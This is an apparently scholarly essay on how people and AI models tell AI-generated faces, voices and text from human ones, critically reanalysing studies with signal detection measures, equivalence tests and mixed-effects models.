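The five-minute lesson in Gray and colleagues' study made participants better at telling AI faces from real ones (d′) and more inclined to call faces fake (c). It pointed out flaws in six AI faces and included a short practice round with feedback. Online workers who took the lesson caught 51% of the fakes, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Based on the average d′ and c, about 12 of those 20 percentage points came from greater suspicion and the rest from greater sensitivity. The trained and untrained groups were different people, so the study did not measure how much any individual improved. Trained participants also took nearly twice as long over each face, so some of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully.

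Training improved the online workers' sensitivity, but only from tending to classify the faces the wrong way round to barely telling them apart. The trained workers made fewer mistakes, but an employer could have got more information by reversing the untrained workers' verdicts.

In a study by Kramer and colleagues, reference pictures also made people better at telling AI images of celebrities from real photographs and less inclined to answer "real". Without reference pictures, d′ was 0.10 and c was −0.49. When another group saw each image between two photographs of the same celebrity, labelled as real, d′ was 0.46 and c was −0.10. Again, more than half of the increase in fakes caught came from the weaker leaning towards "real".

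### The intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 32 US government analysts. The images included portraits, full-length pictures and groups, and the AI versions came from diffusion models. Analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation on typical flaws, and judged another 40. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Their criterion shifted slightly towards "AI", by −0.12 in the paper's coding or +0.12 in the coding used here. This shift was not significant (p = 0.23), but with only 32 analysts it could still be real.

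This is better evidence of learning than a rise in fakes caught. But Kamali and colleagues also report a 14.2-point rise in accuracy on real images, which they treat as the main source of the improvement. That figure doesn't measure the effect of training.

Half of the analysts judged image set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. To estimate the training's effect, we should average the two groups' changes, which cancels out any difference in difficulty between the sets. The 14.2 points are instead the difference between the two groups' changes. If training helps both groups equally, subtracting one change from the other removes its effect and leaves only twice the difference in difficulty between the sets.

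Averaging the changes gives a gain of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI images. The overall gain is then between 5 and 6 points, not the published 9. The rise in d′ is unaffected, because Kamali and colleagues calculated it from rates averaged over both orders. The corrected figures also fit the signal detection results. Better sensitivity improved accuracy on both kinds of image, while the slight shift towards answering "AI" added to the gain on AI images and cancelled most of the gain on real ones.

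All the analysts had the training, so practice could account for part of the improvement. Accuracy in Rehman's coffee-break group rose by only 0.2 points, which suggests that practice without feedback has little effect.

### Is spotting faces and voices one skill?

Ivory and colleagues tested whether people who are good at detecting AI faces are also good at detecting AI voices, as they should be if people differ in a general ability to detect AI. The same people judged 40 faces and 40 voices. The average d′ was 0.85 for the Firefly faces and 0.20 for the cloned voices. Scores on one task explained only 2% of the variation in scores on the other, a correlation of about 0.15 (p = 0.053). The paper's title describes detection as "not domain-general".

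The data don't justify such a firm conclusion. Each d′ comes from only 20 real and 20 AI items, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce about three quarters of the variation in the voice scores. Even if both tasks depended on the same ability, the scores could hardly correlate above 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.15 is therefore compatible with a moderate link between the abilities or no link. Longer tests would help more than extra participants by making each person's score more reliable.

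Confidence did carry over from faces to voices, with confidence on one task explaining 66% of the variation in confidence on the other. It modestly predicted accuracy with faces but did not predict accuracy with voices. Someone who has proved good at spotting AI faces should take a separate test before anyone relies on their judgment of a voice recording.

### What fixed items leave out

When many people judge the same items, researchers can see which ones are hard to judge. Kramer and colleagues used real photographs that other people had judged in an earlier experiment, and the two groups tended to doubt the same photographs (a correlation of 0.66). Gray and colleagues had about 60 judgments of each face from each group, so they could see that training helped online workers by more than 10 points on 47 of the 80 AI faces and made them worse on nine. Researchers can't use this method with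 live chats to tell whether a witness was convincing or a conversation just happened to go well.

Researchers also choose which items participants judge. Miller and colleagues excluded AI faces with obvious flaws, and Lavan and colleagues regenerated voices with audible faults. They argue that a deceiver would do the same. This selection is reasonable for estimating how dangerous carefully chosen fakes are, but the resulting d′ doesn't show how well people can detect the generator's typical output.

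How researchers choose and clean the real items matters just as much. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the human and the AI recordings to treat them alike. This may have removed some of the cues listeners use to tell that a speaker is human.

A judge can't question a recording. A listener who suspects a cloned voice on the phone can ask about something only the real speaker would know, or notice an odd pause before the answer. Lavan's listeners heard only a prepared sentence from someone they had never met. Lavan and colleagues point out that people who know the speaker well might find the same clone less convincing.

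## Whether the difference is absent or only missed

A low d′ can mean that the judges missed a difference between the AI's output and human output, or that the two have the same mix of features, so nobody could tell them apart. The judges' answers look the same in both cases. If a speaker's sister would catch a voice clone that strangers accept, for example, the recording contains a difference that the strangers missed.

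If a judge can't tell humans from AI systems, only a better judge can show that a difference was missed, and another failure wouldn't show that there is none. The total variation distance measures how much the two kinds of conversation really differ. It is the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any rule for sorting conversations into "human" and "AI" could achieve. Each judge's own gap is therefore a minimum for this distance, apart from sampling error. When people call 67% of humans and 54% of AI witnesses human, the conversations differ by at least 13 percentage points on this scale, but they could differ by 90.

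### One choice each from 3,824 people

Zhao and colleagues studied this problem using answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which participants read a short story about deception, irony or misunderstanding and answer a question about what a character thinks or means. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that faulty reasoning couldn't reveal which ones came from the AI. They then paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5.

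Each person read one story and one pair of answers, and made one choice. Half had to find the human's answer and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received the same instructions and judged the pairs containing their own answers.

| Judge | AI answers from | Asked to find | Published d′ | Share correct (estimate) | d′ from that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | the AI | 1.36 | 77% | 1.1 |
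| People | GPT-4 | the human | 1.10 | 72% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the AI | 0.79 | 65% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the human | −1.11 | 29% | −0.8 |
| People | GPT-5 | the AI | 0.77 | 66% | 0.6 |
| People | GPT-5 | the human | 0.27 | 56% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the AI | 2.09 | 91% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the human | 2.01 | 90% | 1.8 |

The published values aren't comparable with a d′ from a one-partner test. Zhao and colleagues calculated z(H) − z(F) without the division by √2 that a choice between two items requires, which makes the values about 1.4 times too large. Their correction for perfect scores has the opposite effect. They calculated d′ separately for each pair, from four judgments with the right answer first and four with it second. A judge who gets all eight right then has corrected rates of 90% and 10%, which give a d′ of 2.56. This is the highest possible value, so GPT-5's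 2.09 is close to the maximum.

The last two columns correct for both distortions by estimating, to within about two percentage points, the share of correct choices that would produce each published average, and then applying the √2 rule to that share. The published values are about a third too large for people, while the distortions nearly cancel for GPT-5 as judge.

To find out how much information the texts contained, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to pick out the human answer in each pair from 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. It was 98.3% accurate for the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% accurate for those with GPT-5. People identified the human answer in only about 56% of the GPT-5 pairs, even though the texts contained enough information to avoid most of their errors.

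The classifier had an advantage over people because it was trained on labelled answers to the same eight stories, while they had no examples. But GPT-5 had no labelled examples either, and it did almost as well as the classifier. This is good evidence that a reader can find the difference without training on these particular texts, although a model may be better at recognising its own output than that of another company's model.

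The reason people did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4 is less clear. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the answers had become more alike and that people were also using them badly. People's scores fell by 11 to 16 percentage points and the classifier's by 6, which would suggest that the problem was how people read the answers. But the classifier lost more in d′, which would suggest that the answers themselves had become harder to tell apart. Because the classifier was so close to 100%, we can't tell from these data how much each explanation contributed.

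### Finding the AI is easier than finding the human

In the signal detection model, a judge who knows that one answer is a human's and the other an AI's compares two impressions, so accuracy should be the same whether the judge is asked to find the human's answer or the AI's. But people did better when asked to find the AI's, by about 5 points with GPT-4's answers and 10 with GPT-5's. A general tendency to judge answers as human can't explain this, because it doesn't affect a choice between two answers. The order of the answers can't explain it either, because Zhao and colleagues balanced it.

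People seem to have looked at different features depending on which answer they were asked to find. When they had to find GPT-5's answer, their choices depended on the informative features more than they would have with random weights. This was not clearly true when they had to find the human's answer (p = 0.32). Perhaps people search for signs of whatever they have been told to find. Someone looking for an AI may notice heavy punctuation, while someone looking for a human may look for insight into the characters, which GPT-5's answers also had. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

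The wording of the question may matter in imitation games too. Jones and Bergen asked their side-by-side judges to pick the human, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of games. If the wording has the same effect in live chats, asking the judges to pick the AI would have given GPT-4.5 a lower win rate. It may not, since chatting is very different from comparing two paragraphs, but this would be easy to test.

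The wording of the question had a more extreme effect when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whichever question it got. Its own answers were usually longer than the human ones, so it tended to be right when asked to find the AI and wrong when asked to find the human. Its d′ of −1.11 therefore doesn't reflect a fixed but mistaken idea of how humans write. It also favoured whichever answer came first, so its estimated shares are the roughest in the table.

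### A cue that had gone out of date

People treated length as a sign of AI, which was correct for GPT-4's answers. GPT-5's answers weren't noticeably longer than the human ones. They differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but people made little use of those features and still gave weight to length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned what AI writing looks like from earlier models and hadn't updated their expectations.

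Their best evidence comes from people who used chatbots at least a few times a week. When asked to find GPT-5's answer, these people didn't rely on length and did better than people who used chatbots less. That fits the explanation, but frequent users may differ in other ways, and they did no better at finding the human or at judging GPT-4's answers. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) supports the link with experience. Its annotators read non-fiction articles, and those who rarely or never used language models were poor at spotting AI text but confident in their verdicts. The researchers also found five annotators who often used these models for writing and were very good at spotting AI text.

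If people are using old cues, training might help, as it did with some of the AI faces. GPT-5's explanations would be a poor guide for that training, even though it was the best judge. Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's written explanation with the features that predicted its choices. GPT-5 mostly named features that it used, but got the direction of some of them wrong. Its explanations listed an analytical tone, readability and detail as signs of AI, but it treated all three as signs of a human when making its choices. People's explanations matched their own choices better than GPT-5's did.

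### What the teammates gave away

The groups with undisclosed AI teammates are another case of a missed difference. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, people told AI from human teammates with a d′ of 0.12. The statistical model of language and timing had an area under the ROC curve of 0.983 in groups with two humans and one AI, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0. The model did about equally well without any timing information.

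The people used the chat to judge who was an AI, but they relied on misleading cues. They were less likely to suspect teammates who wrote conversationally, even though the AI agents wrote more conversationally than the humans. They also tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but reply speed didn't reliably distinguish AIs from humans in the mixed groups. Across all groups, the AIs were, if anything, slower once other cues were taken into account. More useful cues, such as the AIs' sparing use of function words ("the", "of", "and"), are hard for a reader to notice.

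Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, used a classifier instead of human judges, who they argued set a low bar. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of real users, then trained the classifier to tell these replies from human ones. When the prompt included a standard description of the user, the classifier was always at least 85% accurate. Better prompts and choosing the most humanlike of 20 candidate replies lowered its accuracy to 70–80%, but the replies that were hardest to detect were also less like what the real user had said. Most of the models were small, so these results are weak evidence about the best current systems. Because no people judged the same replies, the study shows that a difference was present but not whether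 readers would have missed it.

### Reading someone else's conversation

A conversation can also fail to bring out a difference that other questions would have exposed, and even a good reader cannot find that difference in the transcript. If the judge's own questions matter a lot, people who only read transcripts should be much worse at spotting the difference than the people who held the conversations.

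At first, judges who questioned the witnesses themselves seemed to do better than people who only read the transcripts. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students 50 transcripts each from the games on Jones and Bergen's website. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original judges. The students called the best GPT-4 witness human in 78% of cases and real humans in 58%, a d′ of −0.57. But the original judges had come to the website through social media, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they asked the questions.

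In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison in 2025 with students from the same university in both roles, and the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 4. Judges who asked the questions were 64% accurate and readers 60%, which wasn't a significant difference. Either interaction matters less than Turing supposed or, as the researchers also suggest, the judges didn't know which questions to ask. The second explanation is quite believable, because most judges in the later side-by-side games made small talk.

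### Bad at judging, or only leaning?

The 2025 experiment also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, which was right only 49% of the time. Rathi, Bergen and Jones concluded that the model was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and AI, but their figures point to a different conclusion.

| Judge | Humans called human (H) | AI called human (F) | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
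| Students who asked the questions | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Students who read transcripts | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o distinguished humans from AIs about as well as the students did. Its accuracy was low because it answered "human" 81% of the time, although 64% of the witnesses were AIs. With the same d′ and no bias toward either answer, it would have been right about 64% of the time. The 95% interval for its d′ runs from roughly 0.45 to 1.0, so it could be somewhat better or worse than the students, but its low accuracy isn't evidence that it was worse.

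GPT-4 failed differently as a judge in the 2024 study. It labelled only 35% of real humans as human, but 71% of the transcripts with the best GPT-4 witness. These rates give a d′ of −0.94 and a criterion of −0.08, so it had almost no bias toward either label but tended to get them the wrong way round.

In Laubrock's study of German texts, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The d′ for the models' own answers was often near zero or negative. A judge can therefore miss a difference even when its internal states contain the information needed to detect it.

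The models' leaning toward one answer made their answers even less informative. In 23 of 36 tests, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The order of the options could decide which answer that was. OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order and none with the other. Across all comparisons, swapping the options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16, so it mainly changed the leaning, as the stated share of AI texts did. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should therefore ask in both orders and average its graded preference, because a single answer of "human" or "AI" may mostly reflect the prompt.

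Larger commercial models had the same weakness. In pilot work, Laubrock asked four of them about the chat messages, including the two that had written the AI messages. Those two labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI. Yet the confidence ratings of one of the two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the messages with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. It could often tell which messages were more likely to be AI, but its threshold for labelling a message as AI was so high that it almost never did.

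*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, moves a model's cut-off without changing its ability. Three models answered factual questions 168,000 times, and the study measured how well the probability they gave their own answers separated right ones from wrong ones. Raising the temperature moved the cut-off, but also raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, even as fewer answers were right. The distributions for right and wrong answers also differed in width in every condition. If the same is true when models judge who is human, a d′ from a single pair of rates, such as GPT-4o's 0.73, is less reliable for a model than for people.

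### Better judges for the side-by-side games

*Inverse Turing Bench* tests whether AI judges can identify the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's side-by-side games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for word patterns typical of language models, was right most often. The figures for human judges come from the original games.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
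|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero (witness's words only) | 89% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

When the AI had a persona, human judges chose wrongly more often than not. The two language models dropped to not much better than chance, but GPTZero remained accurate. The persona, a slangy 19-year-old, thus removed or reversed most of the signs that people and language models rely on, but left statistical traces in the wording. Similarly, LLaMa's near-tie with humans in the original games doesn't mean the two were indistinguishable, because a detector could find a difference even though the judges as a group barely favoured either witness.

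GPTZero differs from a human judge in more than accuracy. It picked out ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. The researchers describe GPTZero as more of a language-model detector than an AI detector. They warn that the best judges were released after the AI witnesses and may have been trained on similar output. A new kind of AI system could evade such a detector while seeming obviously artificial to other judges.

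With an older tool, researchers might have concluded that no difference existed. In 2024, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues tried a measure of how predictable each witness's words were, and it classified only 47% of the best GPT-4 witness's transcripts correctly. A more elaborate measure reached 69% across all witnesses. The 89% result came from different transcripts, so the rise isn't a clean measure of progress, but it shows the risk of declaring a difference absent because existing detectors can't find it.

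People are still sometimes better than AI models at telling whether a speaker is human or a machine. *Human or Machine?* played spoken dialogues to nine AI models, which were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. Several models called nearly everything human and another leaned heavily towards "machine", so the average is a poor measure of how well any of them could hear the difference. Even the best model, though, was right only 63% of the time.

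### Which judge should count?

Fraud and everyday trust depend on whether ordinary people notice the difference. Someone reading a message from a supposed relative doesn't have a trained classifier, so a clue that only software can find doesn't protect them unless someone runs the software. Even then, the software may not help much. GPTZero was 77% accurate when it labeled the benchmark's dialogues one at a time. If it mislabels humans and AIs at the same rate and one account in ten is an AI, about 73% of the accounts it flags as AI would belong to humans.

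The paper on the teammate experiment also links this to accountability, because people online decide whom to believe and whom to blame partly by assuming that they are dealing with a person. If they can't tell that they are dealing with an AI, that assumption misleads them, even if a classifier could have found a difference in the logs.

A claim that an AI system's output matches human output needs a much harder test. Pagan and colleagues consider social scientists who use language models in place of human participants. If the simulated posts are friendlier than real ones, conclusions about online hostility will be wrong even if every reader finds the posts convincing. Whether ordinary judges can tell the simulated posts from real ones is therefore almost irrelevant here, and even if the best available judge can't, that supports the claim only provisionally.

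Both standards are legitimate, but they support different claims, and researchers often use evidence that people missed a difference to suggest that there was none. Zhao's answers, the teammates' chats and the side-by-side transcripts all contained differences that a better judge could use. These results show that people often can't tell AI from human, or even get it backwards, but they don't show that the two are indistinguishable.

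The distinction also affects which remedies could work. When people miss a difference, practice with feedback or a detector may help them notice it. If the difference were absent, careful reading would not help, and people would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or a call to a number they already know.

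## What sample and what test a claim of no difference needs

An experiment can also miss a difference because it has too few judgments, however good the judges are. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with a difference of zero, and data from a small experiment are compatible with many other values too. Yet researchers often conclude that an AI has passed because judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This mistake is also common outside AI research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

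### Thirty-six games in Finnish

The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* took place in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the AI witness. Each participant was the judge in one game and the human witness in another, switching between the two on the same screen. The judge typed a question, saw replies from the human and the model side by side, picked the one that seemed human and rated their confidence from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain"). After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. The researchers preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language.

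They measured accuracy with the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong and 0 if right and wrong verdicts are equally common. Verdicts with a confidence rating of 1 count as "undecided". They are neither right nor wrong but stay in the denominator, so they bring the ratio closer to zero. For example, 20 right, 5 wrong and 11 undecided verdicts give a ratio of 0.42, but it would be 0.60 without the undecided ones.

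In the Finnish test, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio of right minus wrong verdicts to all verdicts is 1/36, or 0.03. The standard deviation was 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97/√36 = 0.16 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If undecided verdicts count as half right, this interval corresponds to an accuracy of 35% to 68%, or a d′ of about −0.55 to 0.65. It includes a perfect tie, but also GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 from the 2024 one-partner experiment.

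The researchers counted the test as passed because the ratio didn't differ significantly from zero. If ChatGPT 5.2 had been as detectable as GPT-4, with judges right about 60% of the time, a test with 36 games would still have produced a "pass" about four times in five. For the model to have an 80% chance of failing, judges would have had to be right a little over 70% of the time. Under this rule, the fewer games researchers run, the harder it is for any AI to fail. The data don't establish a tie, though they do rule out an AI as obvious as GPT-4-Turbo was when 36 of 37 judges identified it, and they give no support to the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance.

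An overall ratio near zero also doesn't mean that the replies were alike, because an average can hide results in opposite directions. Judges made 178 judgments after individual questions, and the researchers classified each by the kind of evidence the judge had used. The ratio was −0.35 for judgments based on language style, 0.14 for those based on signs of a personal self, and 0.29 for those based on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models. (The evidence for the last figure is weaker than the paper's table suggests, with p = 0.059.) Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 judgments, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

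### How to test for equivalence

An experiment can show that any difference is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still be negligible. The researcher then checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the true difference is at least that large in the positive direction, and does the same for the negative direction. If the data contradict both assumptions at the 5% level, the true difference probably lies within the margin.

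An ordinary test assumes there is no difference, and weak data can't overturn that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes there is a difference large enough to matter, so researchers need data strong enough to reject that assumption before they can claim there is no such difference.

Both one-sided tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out this rule formally and requires researchers to fix the margin before the experiment. Otherwise they could look at the result and choose a margin just wide enough to contain the interval. For example, the 90% interval for the Finnish ratio runs from −0.25 to 0.30, so anyone who counted a ratio of 0.31 as negligible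 could claim that the model and the humans were equivalent.

### BEAGLE and its margin

Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalence test in *BEAGLE*. BEAGLE is a system that uses language models to imitate beginners writing Python programs, including their mistakes and repeated attempts to fix them. Seventy-one people each watched 12 animated recordings of code being written, six from real students and six from BEAGLE, and labelled each as a real student's or AI-generated.

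Participants judged 62.2% of the real recordings and 56.6% of the simulated ones to be real, which gives a d′ of 0.15 and a criterion of −0.24. Accuracy was 52.8%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.053 against chance, so the result was close to showing that people could tell the difference. Wang and colleagues then tested d′ against a margin of ±0.3. With a standard error of 0.087, the test against +0.3 gave p = 0.038 and the test against −0.3 gave p < 0.001, so d′ was equivalent to zero within that margin. The 90% interval runs from just above 0.00 to 0.29, so it barely excludes zero and barely stays within the margin.

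The table applies the same margin to results from earlier experiments. The researchers didn't choose this margin, so the table only illustrates the possible outcomes. Its 90% intervals are approximate, and "different from zero" refers to the ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Comparison | d′ | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within ±0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned and human voices (172 listeners) | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 | Yes | Yes |
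| BEAGLE and student recordings | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.29 | No | Yes |
| Undisclosed AI and human teammates | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT 5.2 and humans in Finnish | 0.05 | −0.44 to 0.55 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 with persona and humans | −0.87 | −1.08 to −0.66 | Yes | No |

The Finnish test has the d′ closest to zero, but its interval is too wide to provide evidence of equivalence. The cloned voices are both significantly different from human voices and equivalent to them. Both results can hold because a large experiment can detect a difference smaller than the equivalence margin, but they raise the question of whether a margin of 0.3 is too generous.

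A d′ of 0.3 means an unbiased judge is right 56% of the time when judging one partner and 58% when comparing two side by side. That d′ is nearly as large as the difference between GPT-4 and humans in the 2024 experiment, and larger than the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Wang and colleagues call their margin a negligible effect size but don't say why. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value would have been about 0.26 and the test would have failed. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, use ±0.1 in an example and acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary.

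Whether 0.3 is negligible depends on how people will use the result. Being right 58% of the time is very little help to one person deciding whether a stranger is human. But if 101 people with that accuracy compared the same two accounts and voted, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, if their errors were independent. So a margin that is reasonable for a private conversation could be much too wide for a platform where thousands of people see the same account.

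Tomek and colleagues explain that drug regulators, by convention, count a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 and 1.25. Imitation games have no such convention, so readers need to know what margin the researchers chose. Lakens recommends that abstracts claiming equivalence give the margin. BEAGLE's abstract uses the phrase "statistically equivalent to chance" without giving one.

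Wang and colleagues also conclude that the recordings are perceptually indistinguishable from real ones. Experienced programmers did no better than other raters, which they say suggests that the limit was set by the recordings. But the raters' comments they report give reason for doubt. Some clues did help to tell the recordings apart, such as long documentation comments, which students rarely write under time pressure, and loading the maths library before the program needed it. People who knew about these clues might have done better.

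### How many judgments are enough

In a side-by-side game, each verdict is either right or wrong. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard deviation of a single verdict is 50 percentage points, so a margin of 5 points is a tenth of a standard deviation. Lakens gives a formula for the number of observations needed in each of two groups, and comparing one group with a fixed value such as 50% takes half as many:

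n = (zα + zβ/2)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin in standard deviations. For tests at the 5% level with a 90% chance of establishing equivalence if true accuracy is 50% (90% power), both z values are 1.645. The required sample is 3.29² / 0.1², or about 1,080 judgments.

| Margin around 50% | Equivalent d′ | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.54 | 120 |
| 10 points | 0.36 | 270 |
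| 5 points | 0.18 | 1,080 |
| 2 points | 0.07 | 6,760 |

Jones and Bergen's 1,023 side-by-side games were split among six AI witnesses, which left too few games per witness to show that any of them tied with the humans to within 5 points.

These numbers can be too low. If judges are really right 52% of the time, which is still inside a 5-point margin, a study needs about 2,400 judgments for 90% power. One-partner games also need more judgments, because researchers have to estimate two rates, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. When both are near 50%, showing that they differ by less than 5 points takes about 2,165 judgments of humans and 2,165 of AIs.

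Lakens offers a more lenient rule for researchers who have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular margin. They can use the smallest difference that their sample gives them adequate power to rule out. He also objects to requiring margins of 0.1 standard deviations in replications when the original researchers never had to predict so precisely. That objection is fair for replications, but anyone who claims that an AI matches humans is making the precise claim themselves. With 36 games and 90% power, his rule would give a margin of about 27 points, so any accuracy from 23% to 77% would count as a tie. Lakens accepts that such wide margins would show how little we can learn from the data.

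### Averaging judges who lean in different directions

The figures above are for independent judgments, but most experiments collect several judgments from each person. Many researchers then combine everyone's answers into one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which makes d′ too small when some judges answer "human" more readily than others. For example, if two judges are equally good at telling humans from AIs but differ in how readily they answer "human", the d′ calculated from their combined answers will be lower than the d′ of either judge.

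| Judge | c | Humans called human (H) | AI called human (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | −1 | 93% | 69% | 1.00 |
| Suspicious | +1 | 31% | 7% | 1.00 |
| Average of the two rates | 0 | 62% | 38% | 0.62 |

Both judges have a d′ of 1, but the d′ calculated from their averaged rates is 0.62. Pooling mixes the difference between their cut-offs with the variation in their impressions. This makes the human and AI curves look wider, and so closer together in standard deviations. The averaged criterion of 0 is also misleading, because it suggests an unbiased judge when neither judge is unbiased.

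If judges have the same ability but their cut-offs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, pooling their answers gives d′/√(1 + σ²) instead of d′. This is 11% too low when σ is 0.5 and 29% too low when σ is 1. Pooling leaves a true d′ of zero unchanged, but it can shrink a real difference enough to put it inside the equivalence margin. BEAGLE's d′ comes from pooled answers. If its raters' cut-offs had a standard deviation of 0.5, correcting for pooling would raise the upper end of the 90% interval from 0.29 to 0.32, and the equivalence test would fail.

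An alternative is to calculate d′ for each judge and average the results. But judges who see only a few witnesses often have a rate of 0% or 100%, which must be corrected first. One correction adds 0.5 to every count. Another common one replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of witnesses of that kind. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two in thousands of simulated experiments. Adding 0.5 always made the average d′ too low, while the 1/(2N) rule could make it too low or too high and was usually further off.

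The errors were worst for judges who strongly favored one answer. In one simulation, the judge had a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, and made 100 judgments. The average estimate under the 1/(2N) rule was 0.56. Such a judge says "human" to nearly everyone and has a true hit rate of 99.6%, so a typical run of 50 humans produces a hit rate of 100%. The rule cuts that to 99%, and at rates this high even a small change in the percentage changes d′ a lot.

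### A model that keeps judges and witnesses apart

Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a mixed-effects probit model, which analyses each answer separately instead of averaging first. They apply it to lie detection, with "lie" as the signal. With "human" as the signal, the basic version is:

P(judge answers "human") = Φ(−c + d′ × x)

Here x is ½ when the witness is human and −½ when it is an AI, so the equation gives z(H) = −c + d′/2 and z(F) = −c − d′/2. These are the usual formulas for d′ and c, rearranged. The regression slope is d′ and the intercept is −c.

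The mixed-effects version adjusts both numbers for each judge, because judges differ in leaning and in ability. It also adds an adjustment for each witness, because some people seem more human than others, and for each item, such as the topic or question. These adjustments are called *random effects*. The model treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. A judge who gave only a few answers and got them all right no longer needs a correction, because the model combines those answers with information about how much judges generally differ.

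Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, analyse the same data in two ways. They generated the data to resemble a real experiment in which 106 judges each watched 40 videos, half of them showing lies. Calculating d′ for each judge and averaging gave 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.085 to 0.10. A mixed model also gave a d′ of about zero, but its interval ran from −0.375 to 0.365. A researcher with a margin of 0.3 could claim equivalence from the first analysis but not from the second.

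The second analysis gives an interval four times as wide because it also covers other similar videos, while the first applies only to those 40. The videos varied a lot in how deceptive the speaker seemed, with a standard deviation of 0.58. With 20 videos of each kind, this variation alone gives d′ a standard error of about 0.18, which recruiting more judges would not reduce. For 90% power with a margin of 0.3, the experiment would need about 80 videos of each kind, even with unlimited judges.

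We get BEAGLE's standard error of 0.087 by treating all 852 judgments as independent. If the standard error were 8% larger, the test would no longer show equivalence. The real recordings came from a pilot study with 13 sessions. If the raters saw 13 recordings of each kind, and how real the recordings seemed varied by a standard deviation of only 0.1, about a sixth of the variation among the videos, the standard error would rise by about 10%, which is enough to change the result.

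Researchers can combine the two methods by running the equivalence test on the mixed model's estimate. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides code to do this for people's ratings of real and digitally altered images.

A wider interval doesn't show that an earlier finding was wrong. In the first study of *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, an analysis of averaged judgments supported the researchers' hypotheses, but a mixed model did not. Later studies had more statistical power, and their mixed models supported the hypotheses too.

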